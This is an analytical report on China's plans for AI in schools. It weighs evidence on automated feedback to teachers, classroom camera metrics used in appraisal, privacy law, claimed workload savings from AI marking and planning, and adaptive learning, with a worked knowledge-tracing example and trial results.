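*Automated Feedback to Peer Tutors Increases Their Talk Moves and Learner Reasoning* (Demszky, Hicke and colleagues, November 2026) describes a larger trial. It involved 1,030 volunteer tutors, mostly high school students, who prepared small online groups for the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university admission test. After most sessions, tutors in the feedback groups received a report showing how much of the talking they had done and moments from their own transcript. Every second report also included suggestions written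 by a large language model.

These tutors invited learners' ideas 8 percent more often than the comparison group and built on them 9 percent more often. Learners voiced their reasoning 15 percent more often, which amounts to only about one extra instance every four hours. Tutors without feedback did 91.5 percent of the talking, and feedback didn't change that share. Practice-test results didn't improve either.

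The interviews help explain this. Several tutors had switched from asking "any questions?" to "what questions do you have?", a change the developers had written into the model's instructions. A tutor can change a phrase in one session but can't make a silent group answer, and ten of the 17 tutors interviewed said getting learners to take part was their hardest task.

Some of the reports were also misleading. One learner said her report showed about 1 percent engagement even though the group had been answering in the text chat. Developers could catch such problems by asking students, but *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026) notes that developers usually check their measures against experts' labels and rarely against students' own views.

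Showing the share of talk during the session may work better. In an earlier trial of one-to-one tutoring that Demszky, Hicke and colleagues cite, a live meter raised students' share of the talk by 13 to 14 percent. This may not carry over to a class of 50, where each pupil can leave the talking to someone else.

AI can also help train teachers without measuring their real lessons. In *TeachUp* (2026), new teachers who got AI-generated prompts while watching lesson videos applied the strategies better in a new teaching task, according to expert ratings. *The Role of Automated Post-Rehearsal Feedback on Pre-Service Mathematics Teacher Questioning* reports that 27 trainees asked more probing questions over three rehearsals with a simulated class. All of them got feedback, so practice alone might explain the gain.

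Together, the trials suggest that teachers act on feedback, at least when it recommends one specific change. They don't yet show that pupils learn more. This evidence justifies offering private feedback to teachers who want it, since it costs little and they can stop using it, but not requiring all teachers to record their lessons.

### Counting raised heads

The most detailed accounts of Chinese systems in daily use come from universities. Many have installed cameras that measure attendance, how many students sit in the front rows, and the "head-up rate" (抬头率), the share of students looking up. Some systems also flag lecturers who arrive late or take phone calls, and write reports with suggestions for improvement. Guangming Daily's *大学课堂评价需要什么样的标尺？* (2026) reports that some universities rank their departments by these figures.

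The figures are often wrong. The newspaper cites a review of 104 studies in which false detections averaged as much as 41.5 percent in real classrooms with changing light and many people. One university's own test found an error rate of about 12 percent for heads, mainly because the system mistook students writing notes for inattentive ones. A lecturer whose students take notes could therefore score lower than one whose students only look at the slides.

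Xu Gaoming, a professor at Changzhou University, said most universities treat the data as background information and don't tie it to pay or promotion. Gao Ming, a researcher at Liaoning University, said a few already count it in appraisals or in deciding who may lead a course. Li Mingliang, a professor in Tianjin, thought such links hadn't yet gone beyond trials. It is hard to tell who is right without a public list of universities' rules. *Sun Yat-sen University’s AI-powered Classroom Teaching Evaluation Reform System* describes a platform at the university, in Guangzhou, that analyses images, speech and text and sends the feedback to both teachers and administrators.

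Some teachers resist AI. Beijing Normal University's *智能技术支持下的智慧研修服务*, a proposal for an AI-supported training service, attributes this to old habits and a poor understanding of the technology. The Utah interviews suggest teachers can also have good reasons. Three of the 13 worried about privacy or links to appraisal, and a coach said teachers wondered whether their principals could see the data.

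### The case against appraisal

Appraising teachers by classroom data makes sense only if the data track good teaching. Xu argues that what the cameras measure has no stable causal link to the quality of a lesson. A student may look up because of a joke, or look down to work through a proof. The number of questions a teacher asks is a better measure than how many students are looking up, but the Utah teachers asked many more questions without any detectable change in their pupils' reasoning.

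Even a sound measure can be unfair to individual teachers. Random errors matter little in an average over hundreds of lessons, but a noisy class, a strong regional accent or a subject that needs more explanation causes the same error every time, and averaging won't remove it. A teacher reviewing her own results in private can discount that error, but in an appraisal she would have to prove it.

People also adapt to whatever managers count. Gao said that lecturers remind students to raise their heads when inspectors come. In *警惕算法偏好与“表演性行为”*, 李 (2026) found a related problem at a primary school in Inner Mongolia, where 86 teachers made 199,600 records of pupils' behaviour in one term. Nearly half the records were about thinking and problem-solving, and only 1 percent were about emotions and resilience, which are harder to see. 李 warns that pupils may start performing the behaviour that earns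 points. A teacher whose bonus depended on asking open questions could quickly learn to do the same, as the tutors' new phrase shows.

Finally, appraisal can make the data unreliable for everyone else who uses it. A teacher who expects her head teacher to see the report has reason to record a lesson she has taught ten times before, and to leave the phone off when she tries something new, which is when feedback would help her most.

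However, managers already judge teachers, often after one or two visits that the teacher has prepared for, and thirty recorded lessons might well be fairer. Some problems also need a manager's attention, because a report that only the teacher reads does not help pupils whose teacher insults them. In *数据驱动的教师言语行为识别新方法*, 马, 康 and colleagues (2025) extended Flanders's categories to include improper speech, from verbal tics to verbal abuse, and suggested using their classifier to supervise teaching.

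But detecting abuse is different from scoring teachers, and a person still needs to listen to the recording. Suppose a school records 1,000 lessons, 5 of which contain abuse. A detector that catches 4 of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other lessons will raise about 24 alarms, of which about 20 are false. An alarm is a useful reason to listen to a minute of audio, but entering it in a teacher's file would be unjust five times out of six.

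Chen Li, a professor at Beijing Normal University, told Guangming Daily that efforts to get teachers to change their lessons can't last unless schools also change how they evaluate teachers. That is a good reason to reform appraisal, but not to base it on counts of classroom talk. Xu would have colleagues sit in on lessons, talk with the teacher afterwards and write down their judgement. He accepts classroom data for diagnosis but thinks the risks of using it in appraisals far outweigh the benefits.

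### Surveillance or support

The phrase "classroom surveillance" in CSET's introductory note goes too far as a summary of item 7, since the stated purpose is to help teachers improve, but it is more convincing as a warning about what schools may do. A system that analyses every lesson has to record every lesson, and experience at universities shows that cameras bought for teaching can soon be used to produce rankings. It matters a great deal whether the results of Gansu's yearly online "diagnosis" of young teachers go to the teachers or to their head teachers.

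Educators raised the same concern in Guangzhou on 3 December 2026, at a forum on education and AI held alongside the Understanding China Conference. Wang Hong, a professor at South China Normal University, said AI could be useful when it lets teachers reflect on their own work, but opposed using collected data to evaluate them excessively. Andreas Schleicher, who directs education and skills at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), said AI should "empower teachers, not just watch them", and that schools should have it tested for safety and impact first. Lu Xun, from a youth development centre in Shanghai, wanted teachers to set their own goals and get guidance on them.

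Xinhua's *Int'l experts explore teachers' evolving role as AI reshapes education* (2026) put these remarks under a heading about supporting teachers and not monitoring them. The speakers were a little more cautious than the heading, since the phrases "excessive" evaluation and "not just watch" allow for some evaluation and some watching. Still, it is notable that a state news agency carried the criticism so plainly eight months after the plan came out.

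### What the law requires of a recording

Classroom cameras have caused controversy in China before. In 2018, Hangzhou No. 11 High School drew criticism for a system that scanned classrooms every 30 seconds and classified pupils' behaviour and facial expressions. In 2019, China Pharmaceutical University in Nanjing tried face recognition to check attendance and attention. Lei Chaozi, then head of the education ministry's science and technology department, responded that the ministry would restrict and manage the technology, and that schools should collect as little student data as possible.

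The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, treats biometric data and all personal data of children under 14 as sensitive. A school may process sensitive data only for a specific purpose and when truly necessary, and must assess the risks first. If it relies on consent, it must get separate consent for this use, from a parent or guardian if the child is under 14. Rules on face recognition that took effect in June 2025 add further limits. A voiceprint, which an app may store to tell the teacher from her pupils, probably also counts as biometric data.

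The law also prohibits using images from public-safety cameras in public places for any other purpose without separate consent. If a classroom counts as a public place, which is open to dispute, a school would need that consent to use its safety footage under item 8 for the teaching analysis in item 7.

Staff have weaker protection. An employer doesn't need consent for data that is necessary for managing personnel under lawful workplace rules or a collective contract, so a school could argue that a teacher has no right to refuse. She can demand an explanation of an automated decision that seriously affects her, and reject the decision if a machine made it alone. But she might not be able to reject a machine's ranking if the head has signed off on it.

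The ministry's guide is stricter about students. Before recording a lesson, teachers must explain the purpose, scope and method to students and guardians, get their explicit and separate permission, and let them withdraw it at any time. The guide sets no age limit for these rules. For teachers' data, it refers only to the general laws.

Permission from every family is hard to get. If each of 45 families has a 98 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, only about 40 percent of classes will have everyone's consent. A school can seat a pupil outside the camera's view, but the room's microphone will still pick up the child's voice. A microphone on the teacher's collar avoids most of this problem and still lets the school count her questions, though it will miss many of the pupils' answers.

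## Does AI reduce teachers' workload?

Burden reduction, the first aim of item 7, can mean that a teacher works fewer hours, that a single task such as marking homework takes her less time and concentration, or that she works the same hours but spends more of them teaching.

Suppose a teacher works 45 hours a week: 14 in lessons, 6 preparing them, 5 marking and 20 on everything else. Suppose also that AI takes two hours off her preparation and marking.

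| What she does with the two hours | Hours worked | Hours with pupils | Share of time with pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before AI) | 45 | 14 | 31% |
| Goes home earlier | 43 | 14 | 33% |
| Helps individual pupils | 45 | 16 | 36% |
| Attends training and fills in forms | 45 | 14 | 31% |

The teacher spends less time on preparation and marking in all three cases. In the last case, her overall workload for the week is no lighter, even though the software does everything its maker promised. Most Chinese accounts describe the tasks that became shorter but include little about the rest of the teacher's week, so it is hard to tell which row a school belongs in.

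### A teacher's week in Shanghai

The best comparable figures come from TALIS, a survey in which the OECD asks lower secondary teachers about their work. Within mainland China, only Shanghai takes part. In the 2018 round, its teachers reported working 45.3 hours a week, according to China Daily (2019), and spent more time on planning, marking and tutoring than the survey average.

For the 2024 round, Shanghai Normal University's *SHNU International and Comparative Education Research Institute Releases Shanghai TALIS Survey* (2025) gives a sample of 4,078 teachers at 205 schools. Shanghai's teachers again reported longer hours than most. The OECD average was 41 hours a week, as Tushara, in *S'pore teachers teach and mark less, but work longer*, reports. OECD's *The demands of teaching* breaks the week down by task:

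| Share of working time, 2024 | Shanghai | OECD average |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching lessons | under a third | 43% |
| Planning lessons | about 14% | 14% |
| Marking | over 10% | 9% |

Everything else, including meetings, tutoring, talking to parents, professional development and administration, therefore takes up roughly 40 percent or more of a Shanghai teacher's week. The 2018 survey also found that Shanghai's teachers used 85.4 percent of class time for teaching, against an average of 78.1 percent. That is a share of lesson time, so it is consistent with lessons taking up a small share of the week.

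Teachers estimated all these hours themselves. Shanghai is also one of China's richest cities, so a primary teacher in a mountain village may spend the working week very differently.

### Removing duties without AI

The government was trying to lighten teachers' workload well before it turned to AI. In December 2019, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council told local authorities to cut inspections, form-filling and outside tasks in schools. A 2025 notice added eight measures. People's Daily's *切实减轻教师非教育教学任务负担* (2026) reports that a province may generally have no more than 10 items on its "whitelist" of outside matters allowed into schools, and a school should host no more than six such activities a term. Officials may not check on these activities by demanding log-ins or written summaries.

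The newspaper illustrates this with Zhang Chunmei, a primary school teacher in Wansheng, a development zone in Chongqing. She no longer gets orders to patrol hills and rivers or watch for fires. She has five fewer apps to check in to, and her school has merged its weekly meetings into two short ones. Inspectors used to come seven or eight times a term, each time wanting different files and display boards, but now they cover several subjects in one visit. A local education official said the non-teaching burden fell by more than 40 percent on average in 2025. The newspaper doesn't explain how the zone measured this.

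None of these changes needed AI, and one of them removed software. Gansu province has also told its localities to remove apps that offices had made schools install to show off "digital achievements" (数字政绩). But under the same province's 2030 target for human-machine teaching, classrooms will get new software, and someone will probably have to count how often teachers use it.

The earlier campaign limits non-teaching duties, while item 7 covers preparation, lessons and marking. A school that makes an AI marking tool compulsory, or sends its staff on an AI course, could argue that these are teaching duties and so the campaign's limits don't apply.

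### What 81 percent of teachers agreed with

The most widely quoted Chinese figure on time savings is that 81 percent of teachers say AI saves preparation time. 杨 attributes it to the 2025 annual report on the digital literacy of primary and secondary teachers (2025年中国中小学教师数字素养年度报告). The report covers 530,000 teachers in 19 provincial-level regions and came out on 12 May 2026 at a conference in Hangzhou, according to *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (2026), a China Daily article reprinted by Xiamen University.

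CCTV's *人工智能时代教师的“育人”价值更加珍贵* (2026) probably misattributes the 81 percent figure. It cites a different report, on teachers' use of generative AI, which an education ministry centre presented in the same province in the same month. That report had a sample of 86,000 teachers, according to China Education Daily's *AI时代，教师如何做好技术驾驭者* (2026). The two outlets also differ on a result that does seem to come from the smaller survey. One reports that 92.3 percent of teachers have brought AI into their classroom teaching, and the other that they are only inclined to.

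A sample of 530,000 leaves little room for random error, but the larger problem is that it is unclear what teachers meant when they said AI saves time. The published accounts give neither the wording of the question nor the number of minutes saved. Only 14.77 percent of the teachers surveyed used AI every day, so at least 66 percent must have said that it saves time without using it daily. About a third used it only for simple help. A teacher who once saved half an hour on a worksheet could honestly agree that AI saves time, and so could one who saves an hour every evening.

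Teachers who save time on preparation also don't necessarily work less. Item 7 treats it as obvious that AI will lighten their load, but that happens only if AI shortens the task, checking its output takes less time than it saved, and schools don't fill the freed time with new duties. The relief will also be small unless the tasks AI takes over are ones that burden teachers.

### Does the task get shorter?

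AI reduces the time teachers spend planning lessons. In the two English trials, it cut preparation time by about a quarter in one and a third in the other, based on teachers' weekly diaries rather than general impressions. Neither trial measured the length of the whole working week. Sellers promise much larger savings. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, says its work with a teacher-training university in Zhejiang cuts preparation from days to hours.

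The Chinese evidence on marking comes mostly from individual teachers. Xu Sijie, who teaches mathematics in Shenzhen's Longhua district, told China Education Daily that AI saves her over 1.5 hours of marking a day and five to six hours a week. Both figures can be right only if she marks with AI three or four days a week, since five days would save at least 7.5 hours.

The weekly saving she reports is also large compared with the Shanghai figures. Ten percent of a 45-hour week is 4.5 hours, which is more than many teachers there spend on all their marking. Her figure could still be accurate, because the Shanghai average includes subjects such as music and physical education, which produce little written homework. A mathematics teacher with daily exercises to mark is close to the best case for automated grading, so her colleagues in other subjects would probably save less.

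Xu's school uses a commercial product, the 星火智能批阅机, which shares its brand name with iFlytek's large model. The newspaper names the product in the same sentence as her estimate. Such articles probably favour successes, as schools' model cases do, though her figure may still be right. It is also unclear whether she subtracted the time spent scanning the sheets and checking the results.

Other accounts don't include a figure for hours. Dong Yue, who teaches programming at Beijing No. 35 High School, used to read each student's code line by line. Xinhua reports that an AI agent now does the first check. Code is well suited to automated checking because software can run it to test whether it works, which is impossible with a composition.

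In *在AI应用中找到备课新节奏* (李宇龙, 2026), Li Yulong, a new teacher in Chengdu, recalls needing more than ten hours to prepare a 40-minute science lesson on plant nutrients. When Li prepared the same lesson again with the national platform and AI, less effort went into finding materials and more into designing the lesson. Li doesn't say how long the second attempt took, and it would have been quicker in any case because Li had already prepared the lesson once.

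American teachers claim some of the largest time savings. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation surveyed 2,232 of them in spring 2025 for a study with "six weeks a year" in its title. That would be about six hours a week, assuming 40-hour weeks and a school year of about 40 weeks, but it is based on teachers' own estimates. Only 32 percent of those surveyed used AI for their work every week, so the figure can't describe the average teacher.

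### Checking and setting up

AI saves a teacher no time if she has to redo its work. Suppose she takes four minutes to mark a composition, or three hours for a class of 45. With AI, she spends 15 minutes writing the criteria and scanning the pages, then rereads every composition. She saves 75 minutes if she rereads each one in two minutes, 30 minutes if she takes three, and nothing if she takes three minutes and 40 seconds.

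Schools in Zhejiang that recheck everything haven't published timings, so their place on this scale is unknown. According to one teacher's account in 潮新闻, AI marking saves time but requires more thought beforehand. A survey that measured only time would count that as a success.

The extra thinking arises partly because teachers must put into words what they would normally just notice. Huang Jiajia's class in Hangzhou wrote too few details, such as a series of actions or a vivid comparison, so she added a criterion telling the system to look for them. If she had marked by hand, she could have made the same judgement without writing it down. The remaining work may also be harder per minute. If software catches spelling mistakes and leaves the teacher to decide whether an odd sentence is clumsy or original, she loses the easy work that used to give her a rest.

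Some tools need a lot of work before they save any. Liu Jingjing, who teaches Chinese at a secondary school in Wenzhou, has built her own agents, including one that checks whether pupils can recite a text and records the results. If such an agent took six hours to build and saved half an hour a week, it would take 12 weeks to save as much time as it took to build. If ten colleagues used it too, it would reach that point much sooner, provided they teach the same texts and don't each want to change it.

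This extra time doesn't cancel the saving on lesson planning, because the English teachers' diaries already covered all their preparation time. No comparable measurement supports the claims about marking. A school could get one fairly easily by having teachers record all their marking time, including scanning and corrections, for two weeks before a machine arrives and two weeks a term later.

### Where the freed time goes

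The clearest evidence on working hours comes from Britain. Bett's *AI use reaches 80% among teachers in the United Kingdom* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,033 teachers in June 2026, which asked about workload and hours separately. Of these teachers, 51 percent said AI had lightened their workload, but only 35 percent said they worked fewer hours, and 55 percent said they worked the same number. So at least 16 percent reported a lighter workload but not shorter hours.

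Regular users most often reported saving one or two hours a week. They usually spent the time on other work, which TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI* takes as a sign that they already had too much to do. Among teachers under 35, 41 percent reported working fewer hours, compared with 26 percent of those over 55. These figures are self-reported, and nobody compared the teachers with similar ones who had no AI. Bett runs education technology fairs and its partner Lenovo sells computers, so neither had much reason to play down the savings.

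Dong told Xinhua that the time saved on checking code goes to lesson planning, individual guidance and professional development. This may benefit Dong's students and make the job more satisfying. But on this account, the agent has changed how Dong spends working hours, with no sign that it has reduced them.

Better tools also raise the standard for finished work. Li Yulong used to mark experiment records by ticking or crossing the conclusion. With AI's help, Li now comments on how each pupil handled the experiment, worked with others and explained the result. In Tianjin, the physics teacher Jin Wenyang used to go through a whole test paper with the class. He now has AI write a separate study plan for every student, and a teacher reviews each plan before it goes out. If each review took two minutes, this new task would take an hour and a half after every test for a class of 45.

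Something similar could happen with homework, since teachers have less reason to limit it when marking takes less time. China's limits on written homework should prevent this in the compulsory years, at least where schools obey them. The ministry's 2021 notice sets no such limit for upper secondary schools like Xu's group.

Teachers can use AI heavily and still work long hours, as they do in Singapore. Three in four teachers there used AI for teaching in 2024, about double the international average. Tushara reports that they spent fewer hours teaching and marking than in 2018, but that other tasks raised their total from 46 to 47.3 hours a week. AI probably didn't cause the rise, but the figures show that less marking doesn't guarantee a shorter week.

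### Duties that come with the tools

In China, some of the new work comes from efforts to spread AI. Yang Yong, a primary teacher in Chongqing, writes in *教师专业能力不能被“减负”* (杨勇, 2026) that some schools treat replacing human marking as the same thing as reducing teachers' workload, and even count how often teachers use the tools in their digital appraisals. He doesn't say how many schools do this. Liu Jia, a professor of education at Yangzhou University, warned against judging teachers only by how often they use AI, telling Yang that appraisals should also look at how well they guide and care for individual students.

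Usage targets can add to teachers' workload by making them use AI even when it doesn't save time. A teacher with six short compositions to mark might do it faster by hand, but if her school counts uploads, she has to scan them anyway. Junru Primary School's minimum of one use per class this term is too low to do much harm. But the school also has its younger teachers try the system first and tell the company what they need, and the company uses their feedback to improve the product. This helps their colleagues and the company, but it gives extra work to people who are still learning to teach.

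AI products can also add paperwork. In *让数字技术真正为教师所用* (黄郭钰慧, 2026), a researcher at the China National Academy of Educational Sciences writes that some AI products for schools put too much weight on monitoring, recording activity and having teachers fill in data. The article also reports that some teachers feel stressed and tired when using digital tools, though it treats this as part of adapting and not as a general crisis. Its remedies include limiting the use of technical indicators in appraisals.

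One of the article's good examples shows how hard this is. The Jinniu district of Chengdu has built a system with 126 indicators of teachers' behaviour, so that appraisal no longer depends on a single score. A broader appraisal may well be fairer, but teachers will probably have to supply the evidence for the indicators unless software collects it automatically.

Training is the most widespread new demand on teachers. The ministry wants every teacher to receive AI training, and the plan brings AI into the examination and certification of new teachers. Shanghai's Fengxian district has already trained all of its more than 6,000 teachers. Many of them may have wanted it, since most teachers in the 530,000-person survey asked for practical guidance. A teacher who saves 1.5 hours a week would take about 13 weeks to make up the time spent on a 20-hour course, and a teacher who goes back to her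 old methods would never make it up.

The number of systems may also add to teachers' work. The national platform gives direct access to 19 AI tools and, through local channels, to another 59 applications, according to *聚力数字赋能 共育时代新苗* (李萍, 2026). It also connects to 115 other platforms. No teacher has to use all of these, and good connections between them could save teachers from entering the same class list several times. But Xinhua reports that AI platforms in some areas still have trouble exchanging data. If a teacher's marking machine, school platform and provincial platform don't share results, she may have to copy them across by hand.

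The campaign against non-teaching duties gives teachers some protection, since it already bans using log-ins and written summaries as proof that an outside activity took place. The ministry could apply the same rule to AI, but that would be hard to reconcile with the plan's call for routine, data-based supervision of how schools use AI.

### Are these the tasks that weigh on teachers?

Planning and marking take about a quarter of a Shanghai teacher's week, or 11 of 45 hours. If AI cut both by a quarter, as Aila did for planning, she would save about 2.7 hours. This is a rough upper guess for ordinary use, because it applies a result from lesson planning in England to marking in China and assumes that no other work fills the time saved. The saving would still be worthwhile, but it would not reduce the work that takes up the other three-quarters of her week.

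Teachers can find a task stressful even when it takes little of their time. Administration takes only about 6 percent of working time on average across the OECD's members, but about half of teachers say that too much of it is a source of stress. This stress became more common in 18 education systems between 2018 and 2024, but teachers spent more time on administration in only nine of them. Teachers may mind an hour spent on a pointless form more than an hour spent reading compositions.

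Item 7 does not cover paperwork, but some of the most striking time savings come from it. Tang Chen, a Chinese-language teacher in Weihai, Shandong, told People's Daily that compiling a table of students' awards and enrolment details once took two hours by hand. It now takes ten minutes with software, though it is unclear whether the software uses AI. She can check the table against the records without having to judge its quality.

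Chinese teachers seem to want help with marking. In her fieldwork, Liu found that they were most willing to accept AI for "burden-reducing" jobs such as marking and learning analysis, and harder to train in more elaborate uses. Item 7 is therefore probably right to start with marking. In England, by contrast, the National Education Union's February 2026 survey, *State of education*, found that 76 percent of teachers used AI for their daily work but only 7 percent used it for marking. Most used it to make teaching materials. The figure for marking may be low because teachers distrust AI marks, or because fewer English schools have a machine that reads paper homework.

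The OECD's findings also suggest that how schools introduce AI could matter as much as the task it takes over. Across education systems, teachers' stress was more strongly linked to constant change without support than to shortages of staff or equipment. This is a correlation, and stressed teachers may also notice changes more. But a school that introduces a marking machine, a planning agent and a new appraisal system in the same term could easily make its teachers' work more stressful, even if each tool saves some time.

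Removing a duty is often simpler than using AI to help with it. If non-teaching tasks take six hours a week, the 40 percent cut that Wansheng reports would save 2.4 hours. That is nearly as much as the estimated saving from AI, and teachers wouldn't need to learn a new system or check its work.

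## Teaching each student differently

The five agencies want teaching that suits each student, as well as a lighter workload for teachers. In the opening part of the plan's Chinese text, they call for combining 规模教育 (education at scale) with 个性培养 (the development of the individual). Education at scale means teaching large numbers of children a common curriculum. China's basic education system has more than 220 million students, according to Xinhua. Individual development means giving each child work that fits his or her abilities and interests. A teacher can hardly do this for a class of 45, but the agencies expect software to make it possible.

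The plan doesn't specify whether students should take different routes to the same standard or learn different things. Item 6 mentions students' interests, which suggests the latter. But ninth-graders in the same place sit the same zhongkao, the entrance examination for upper secondary school, so a school has good reason to use the software to bring students to the same standard by different routes.

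Chinese schools and companies call at least three practices "personalised". In ability grouping (分层), a teacher or a program divides the class into two or three groups and gives each group its own worksheet. An individual task list gives every pupil a different set of exercises, which doesn't change until the next test. In an adaptive path, the software picks each task only after the pupil has answered the previous one.

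A teacher can check less of the material as it becomes more personalised. For a class of 45, she has to read three worksheets if she uses three groups, and 45 lists if every pupil has one. She can't read adaptive paths in advance, because a pupil who does ten tasks, each chosen according to which earlier answers were right, could follow up to 512 paths. She can check only the stock of exercises and the rule for choosing among them.

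### Records, maps and profiles

The agencies want to build three things for this purpose. They define none of them, so the examples in the table are only illustrations.

| Planned resource | Item | What it would hold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student digital record (学生数字档案) | 6 | A student's work and results over time | Four of ten bracket exercises right in October |
| Map of knowledge, ability and competence (知识、能力和素质图谱) | 11 | Skills and how they depend on each other | Multiplying out brackets comes before solving 3(x − 2) = 12 |
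| Student profile (学生用户画像) | 12 | A summary drawn from the data | Weak in algebra, steady in geometry, likes football |

Under item 6, schools would use the record to keep adjusting each student's learning path to their abilities, traits and interests. The maps are presumably general maps of a subject rather than files on individual children, since the national test base is to share them with all developers. Profiles are for choosing learning resources. The Chinese term for a profile, literally "user portrait", is common in marketing, where companies use these portraits to decide what to show a customer.

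Knowledge is much easier to map than competence. Most mathematics teachers would agree that students should learn brackets before equations with brackets, but there is no similar order of steps for developing curiosity or good judgement. Software built on such a map will probably work best for mathematics and grammar and help little with the broader qualities that the plan also lists.

### From an answer to the next task

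Adaptive software repeatedly estimates what the pupil has mastered, picks a task, and updates the estimate from the answer. A classic way to make this estimate is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method treats each skill as either learned or not learned. Nobody can observe which is true, so the software keeps a probability, L, that the pupil has learned the skill.

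Three more numbers describe the skill. G is the chance that a pupil who hasn't learned it guesses right, S is the chance that a pupil who has learned it slips and gets the answer wrong, and T is the chance of learning it while doing one task. *Deep Knowledge Tracing and Dynamic Student Classification for Knowledge Tracing* (2018) gives the formulas:

After a right answer: E = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

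After a wrong answer: E = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

Learning step, after either: new L = E + (1 − E)T

In an invented example, a pupil starts work on multiplying out brackets with L = 0.40, G = 0.20, S = 0.10 and T = 0.10. She gets the first question right. The chance that she has learned the skill and answers correctly is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the chance that she hasn't and guesses correctly is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Her correct answer therefore raises the estimate to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. The learning step adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.775. She then gets one question wrong and one right.

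| Answer | Estimate before | After the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 40% | 75% | 77.5% |
| Wrong | 77.5% | 30.1% | 37.1% |
| Right | 37.1% | 72.6% | 75.4% |

The wrong answer cuts the estimate by more than half because the formula assumes that pupils who have learned the skill rarely slip. This makes accurate marking important. If the second answer was right but a grading machine misread it, the estimate falls to 37.1 percent instead of rising to 94.5 percent.

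A separate rule chooses the next task. For example, the software might move a pupil on once the estimate passes 95 percent. This pupil would need three right answers in a row from the start to get there. At 37.1 percent, the software might use the map to go back to an easier skill, such as multiplying two numbers in a bracket.

The basic method assumes that each question tests one skill, though later versions relax this assumption. Solving the equation 3(x − 2) = 12 takes several skills. If a pupil multiplies out the bracket correctly but then divides wrongly, the software would lower its estimate of the pupil's skill with brackets, unless it also checks the working. Educators told Xinhua that current systems may struggle to assess students' reasoning in some mathematics problems.

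Standard knowledge tracing also leaves out forgetting. A pupil whose estimate reaches 98.9 percent in June still has the same estimate in September, after a summer without algebra. *StanBKT* (2026) includes a fifth number, the chance of forgetting between one step and the next. But a step is usually an answer rather than a day, so a developer would still have to account for the holiday.

Developers normally estimate these numbers from past answers. *pyBKT* (2021) describes a software library that fits the guess, slip and learning rates to logs of students' work. If most of the logs come from city schools, the estimates for a village class may be wrong from the first question. Many newer systems use neural networks or large models instead of these formulas, but they also have to infer what a student knows from a limited number of answers.

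### "One student, one plan"

Beijing No. 13 Secondary School combines two of the three practices. Its agent writes question sequences for different levels, which is a form of grouping by ability, and personalised assignments for after class. Xinhua reports that the agent identifies gaps shared across the class as well as each student's strengths and weaknesses, so a teacher can also use it to decide what to reteach to everyone.

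Schools in Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing, use the phrase 一生一案, "one student, one plan". Xinhua's short video report *让每一个孩子被“看见”* (2026) shows how this works. AI grades the homework and lists the success rate for each question and each pupil's types of error. Pupils with weak foundations then do consolidation tasks, and those with capacity to spare do extension tasks. As described, this could be two worksheets for two groups rather than a plan for each pupil. The report includes no example of two weak pupils getting different tasks, which would show that the plans are individual.

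Jin Wenyang, a physics teacher in Tianjin, uses an AI tool to produce a separate plan for every student. He had been uneasy about going through whole test papers with the class, because students had made different mistakes and started from different points, so he turned the test analysis into a reusable tool. When he uploads the test data, it creates a class dashboard showing the success rate for each question, the mastery of each topic and the spread of students across levels. It then writes each student a plan that lists their errors and the likely causes, along with advice, suitable materials and a study time.

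Teachers can check every plan, as 杨 reports they do, because the plans change only after a test. If the plans changed after every answer, no teacher could keep up. Checking is most useful for the likely causes of a student's mistakes, since misreading a diagram and running out of time can produce the same test data. None of these accounts includes data on how much students learned, so evidence for such plans has to come from trials elsewhere.

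### What trials of adaptive software found

The largest Chinese trial, reported in *Putting AI to the Test* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 315 rural primary school classes with 8,647 pupils to one of three groups. One used software that fitted exercises to each pupil with AI, another used software without personalisation, and the third did other educational activities without such software. The AI software brought no significant gain in achievement, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out more than a trivial benefit.

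This held for easy and hard test questions, and for pupils who started out weak, average or strong. For the middle third of pupils, the AI software may even have worked worse than the plain version. One possible reason is that standard exercises already suit average pupils, so an algorithm has little to improve and can still choose exercises badly.

The trial is unusually informative because it separates the effect of personalisation from that of the rest of the software. Its public registration, *Adaptive versus Non-adaptive EdTech* (Loyalka, 2021), lists the subject as mathematics for grades four to six and the dates as 4 April to 14 June 2021. The trial's main limits are that it lasted only ten weeks and took place before schools had today's large models. A newer system could explain a mistake in several ways as well as choose the next exercise. But the learning path in item 6 means choosing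 the next exercise, which didn't help in this trial.

In another trial in rural China, with more than 4,000 pupils, Ma, Fairlie and colleagues compared practice on a computer with practice on paper. The software programme raised pupils' grades, but the researchers found no effect on grades from the technology itself, which suggests that most of the gain came from the extra practice.

Results look much better for Squirrel AI, a Chinese company's adaptive teaching system. *When adaptive learning is effective learning* describes two randomised studies with eighth-graders in two provinces. In one, students who used the system gained more on a mathematics test than those taught as a whole class, and in the other they gained more than those taught in small groups. The company's own staff also compared the system with human teachers in *Performance comparison of an AI-based Adaptive Learning System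 in China* (2019), and noted that China had few experiments on adaptive learning.

These results don't contradict the rural trial, because the comparison is different. A student who moves from a whole-class lesson to adaptive software gets a personal path, but also immediate marking, a different amount of practice and the chance to work at their own speed. Any of these could explain the gain. *Which Students Benefit from Personalized Learning* (de Barros and Ganimian, 2021) also notes that adaptive software generally combines so many components that the role of personalisation is hard to identify.

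The same caution applies to the good results from India. J-PAL's *Scaling Personalized Adaptive Learning (PAL) for Math and Language in India* reports that after 18 months, students in schools with adaptive software scored higher in mathematics and Hindi than students in comparison schools. The programme ran far longer than the Chinese one, and its results are very useful to a ministry deciding whether to buy a whole package. But the comparison doesn't show whether a cheaper package without personalisation would have done as well.

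Researchers at Tsinghua University ran two five-week randomised trials of AI-personalised feedback in high-school physics, Jin's subject. *How Students Use AI Feedback Matters* (2025) reports that the effects on achievement and independence depended on how students used the feedback. Even a carefully checked plan that helps other students may therefore do little for one who only looks up the answers.

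### The Stanford review: 52 studies out of 1,686

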